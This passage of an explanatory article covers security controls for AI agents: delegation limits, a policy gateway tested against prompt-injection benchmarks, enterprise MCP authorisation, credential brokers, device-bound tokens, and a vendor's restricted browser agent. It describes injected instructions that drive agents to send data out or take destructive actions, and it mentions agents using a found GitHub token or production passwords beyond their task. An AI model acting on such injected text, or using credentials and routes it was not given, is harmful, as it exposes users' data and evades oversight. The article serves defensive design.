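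Prohibitions, by contrast, accumulate. If the assistant may not combine reading customer records with sending outside email, no later agent may do so either. Muruaga also sets a budget for things like irreversible actions and computing cost, and what earlier agents have used counts against later ones. Otherwise an agent could get a fresh allowance by passing its work on. Software outside the model does all these calculations, because an agent that set its successor's limits could set generous ones.

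Cancelling access along a chain of agents is a further problem. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging a token doesn't tightly link the old one to the new one, and that whether a cancellation is passed on depends on the system. If the employee cancels the assistant's access, the search agent may keep working until its own token expires. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called VERA that deals with this by keeping a map of who delegated to whom. If two people have given the same agent access and one withdraws it, the agent keeps its access through the other.

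### A test with the attack already under way

Muruaga's paper also tests whether limits like these work. His gateway tracks a session's scope, budget and history, and checks each request before it runs. He let the agent make one legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call himself, so the test didn't depend on whether the attack would have worked on the model.

He drew most of the cases from published collections. In one of them, AgentDojo, agents do everyday jobs such as handling email while an attacker plants instructions in the material they work with. Depending on the type of work, 75% to 100% of the attempts to send data out succeeded without the gateway, and none succeeded with it. The gateway also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases from another collection, InjecAgent. Checking actions against the session's declared purpose reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%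 and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because they show only that the software enforces its rules and that the rules covered these attacks. A system that forbids an agent to send messages outside after reading confidential data will stop every attack of that form. Muruaga's proof that no prohibited outcome can occur likewise assumes that somebody has listed every dangerous combination and that the gateway admits requests one at a time. The 12.1% is perhaps more informative, because it suggests that some harmful actions look too much like the agent's assigned job. Muruaga acknowledges that broad categories of action make such overlap more likely.

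The gateway added little delay, with 99% of checks taking 0.24 milliseconds or less on an otherwise idle machine. But across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, it lowered the agents' task performance by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 points in the other. That is roughly one extra failure in every 7 to 12 tasks, which a company handling medical records might accept but which might lead a developer in a hurry to switch the gateway off.

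Muruaga tested his own system, though he has published the code and data. The attacks in his tests came from an adversary. An overeager agent that finds a token and sends it straight to a service would bypass the gateway unless the company had blocked every other path from the agent to that service.

### Letting the identity provider decide

Large companies need a way to apply such policies to thousands of staff and many applications. AI Beat (2026) gives the example of 500 engineers who each use 12 connectors, which makes 6,000 consent screens that the IT department can't see. An extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) called Enterprise-Managed Authorization replaces these screens with a decision by the company's identity provider. The identity company Okta calls its version Cross App Access.

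The process uses token exchange again.

1. The employee signs in to an AI application through the identity provider, which gives the application signed proof of who she is.
2. The application sends this proof back to the identity provider and names the MCP server that it wants to reach.
3. The identity provider checks whether company policy lets this employee use this application with that server. If so, it issues a short-lived signed statement addressed to the server's own authorisation server.
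4. The application presents the statement there. The authorisation server checks that it came from an identity provider it trusts, then issues an access token.
5. The application uses the access token to call the MCP server.

The employee signs in once and never sees a consent screen. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that a company can use the extension to manage access centrally as people join, change departments or leave. Posta, Pathan and Kobler argue in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* that asking each user to consent is the wrong model for a company, and that administrators should decide which people, agents and outside applications may connect. Two of them work for solo.io and one for Okta, and both companies sell products in this area. They have a point, though, because the insurance broker's account manager could approve a connector that her employer's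 policy didn't allow. Model Context Protocol's documentation still describes individual consent as ideal for consumer applications.

The extension has been stable since June 18, 2026, but it relies on a format for the signed statement, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, that was not yet final. The format was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in July, when the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced plans to test whether different companies' products worked together. Companies that adopt the extension now may have to adjust if the draft changes.

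*Zero-Touch OAuth for MCP*, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) announcement that launched the extension, names Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta as adopters, along with a growing number of MCP servers. Seven servers supported it on the first day, including those of Atlassian and Figma. These lists show which products are compatible, but not how many companies have turned the feature on. An MCP group that collects reports from users warns that the extension is only worth having if the identity provider, the AI application and the server's authorisation server all support it. A company therefore gains little if its most sensitive records are behind an older system that doesn't support the extension.

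Even when everything works, the policy covers a connection, not a task. The signed statement identifies the employee and the application, but it doesn't include whether she asked for one sales figure or a copy of the whole customer list. In the earlier formula, the identity provider can help set P, but T must come from elsewhere. Removing the consent screen also takes away one of the employee's few chances to learn what her agent can reach.

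The identity provider can't control access that doesn't go through it. An agent in a user's signed-in browser needs no new token, and neither does one that finds a working key in a file. If the MCP server also still accepts ordinary user consent, the user can connect a personal AI account that way until an administrator disables the option.

### Making the call without showing the secret

A credential broker is a program that holds a credential and makes calls with it on the agent's behalf. When the agent requests a report, for example, the broker checks the request against its rules, adds the credential, calls the service and returns the answer. The model never receives the credential, so it can't send it to an AI company's servers, print it in a log or try it on another service. If a broker had held the GitLab token in NordLayer's first incident, the assistant would have had no reason to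 open the file full of production passwords.

Zhou and Zhang mention two research designs, MiniScope and SUDP. MiniScope selects permissions and also forwards an agent's requests throughout a session without revealing any credential that the agent could reuse. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the matching operation. If the user approves a $50 refund to one customer, the agent can't use that approval to issue a $500 refund.

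A broker can also allow fewer actions than the credential it holds, which helps when a service offers only broad scopes. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, needed its Railway token only for web addresses, but the token could also delete storage. A broker that accepted only requests about web addresses would have refused the deletion.

Hiding the secret achieves much less when the broker has no such rules. A command-line tool with a saved login attaches the credential without showing it to the agent, but the agent can still do everything the login allows. The agent can also obtain a secret it can use directly if the broker forwards a request to create an access token, because the service's reply contains the new token.

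Zhou and Zhang note that these designs work only if the agent goes through the broker. An agent that finds another copy of the key on the same computer doesn't need the broker, so someone has to remove old copies first. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds many credentials in one place, as Drift did with its customers' refresh tokens.

### Tokens that work on only one device

A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy, but a service can tie a token to a cryptographic key. Under DPoP, an OAuth extension for this purpose, the application creates a pair of keys and keeps one private. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the application signs a short message that gives the time and the address it is calling, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token but not the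 private key can't produce the signature.

Browsers can do much the same for sessions. In a design from Google's Chrome team, the browser creates a key when the user logs in. If the computer has a suitable security chip, the browser stores the key there so that software can't copy it. The website issues short-lived cookies, and the browser has to prove that it still has the key before it gets a new one. A stolen cookie may work on another computer for a few minutes, but the thief can't renew it.

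This would have made the theft of Claude sessions in August less damaging. It could also have stopped the model at Anthropic that used a stranger's GitHub token. If the token had depended on a key in its owner's laptop, the copy on the internal system would have been useless.

A defence against copying doesn't stop an agent on the user's own device, because the key is there too and the agent doesn't need to copy anything. When the agent clicks a button in her browser, the browser signs the request as it would if she had clicked it. The signature proves only that the request came from her computer. A command-line tool likewise signs requests for an agent that runs it, and an agent with all of her rights may be able to get signatures from the security chip even though it can't read the key. Cloud Security Alliance writes that for browser agents the session itself is the credential, so nothing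 gets stolen.

Binding a token to one device can limit an agent that runs on another. If a company runs its agents on a separate virtual machine with their own keys, a token bound to an employee's laptop won't work there, and a token bound to the virtual machine won't work elsewhere if it leaks. On the user's own computer, a key that requires a touch or fingerprint, like the passkey check described earlier, would at least stop the agent from using it without the user.

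### Rehearsal, an agent with both sides under one roof

Token, which sells security for AI agents, advises customers to give each agent its own identity, access that fits its job, and a record separate from any human's. It then built an agent, Rehearsal, that had none of these by default. *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives Token's own account from November. Rehearsal answers questions about Token's product by operating it in the user's browser, opening pages, setting filters and filling in forms within the user's session.

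Token added the missing limits itself. While Rehearsal is working, the application dims and locks the screen and shows who is in control. A log records every action, including those Token's software blocked. Rehearsal can read the dashboards but not change them, and it can't save anything until the user approves. It leaves secret fields empty and doesn't send a request that the platform has refused. It identifies the controls on each page from accessibility labels, the hidden descriptions that programs for blind users read aloud.

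The account describes a design, not a controlled test, and Token has a commercial interest in the subject. But the example shows that an agent in a user's session can have less access than the user does. The cookie still grants all 40 of her permissions, but other software blocks the agent from using most of them.

Much of this depends on Token having written both the agent and the application. Rehearsal reports to the application that an agent is in control. An outside agent may have no way to report this, or its developer may choose not to, as Perplexity did when it declined to identify Comet's assistant to Amazon. Most of the restrictions also rely on Rehearsal not taking certain actions, and the maker of a customer database can't count on an unfamiliar agent to hold back in the same way. An outside agent may also be unable to tell which field holds a secret or which button deletes a record.

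The browser can still apply some of the limits because it can detect when its own agent is in control. According to The Hacker News, Chrome's agent asks for approval before payments or mass emails and marks the pages it visited in the user's history. Microsoft lets administrators choose which sites agents can use, and it pauses agents before they enter passwords or card numbers. These controls roughly match Rehearsal's approvals, and Chrome's history gives the user a partial record, but the website receives neither the approvals nor the record.

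Chrome also limits which sites its agent can reach. Google describes a separate check that decides which sites are relevant to the task, so that an agent buying groceries can't read the user's webmail in another tab. It keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The restriction applies inside logged-in sessions and doesn't need the websites' cooperation. But it works by site, so if all 40 of a user's permissions belong to one customer database and the task requires any typing there, the agent may keep all 40.

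Limiting the agent's access further requires the website's cooperation. WebMCP, a draft by Google and Microsoft, would let a site publish a list of actions for agents and mark each one as read-only or consequential, so the agent wouldn't have to guess what a button does. But the actions would still run in the user's session with her full rights. Web Bot Auth, a draft at the IETF, lets an agent sign its requests so that a site can verify which agent sent them. It doesn't cover delegation, so a site can't use it to verify whom the agent is working for.

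Token complains that nothing connects these pieces. The browser has the information that an agent is in control, but neither Google nor Microsoft describes a way to pass it to the website. If a site received a signed request from a named agent, along with proof of what the user had delegated, it could apply Rehearsal's limits to an agent run by someone it doesn't know. The two-name token already provides a format for part of that message, but browsers would have to send something like it with an ordinary click.

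Companies can meanwhile press their software providers. Playtech's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție*, a Romanian summary of Token's account, includes Token's advice to ask each provider whether its audit logs separate agents' actions from employees' and whether it can limit an agent's access to a single task.
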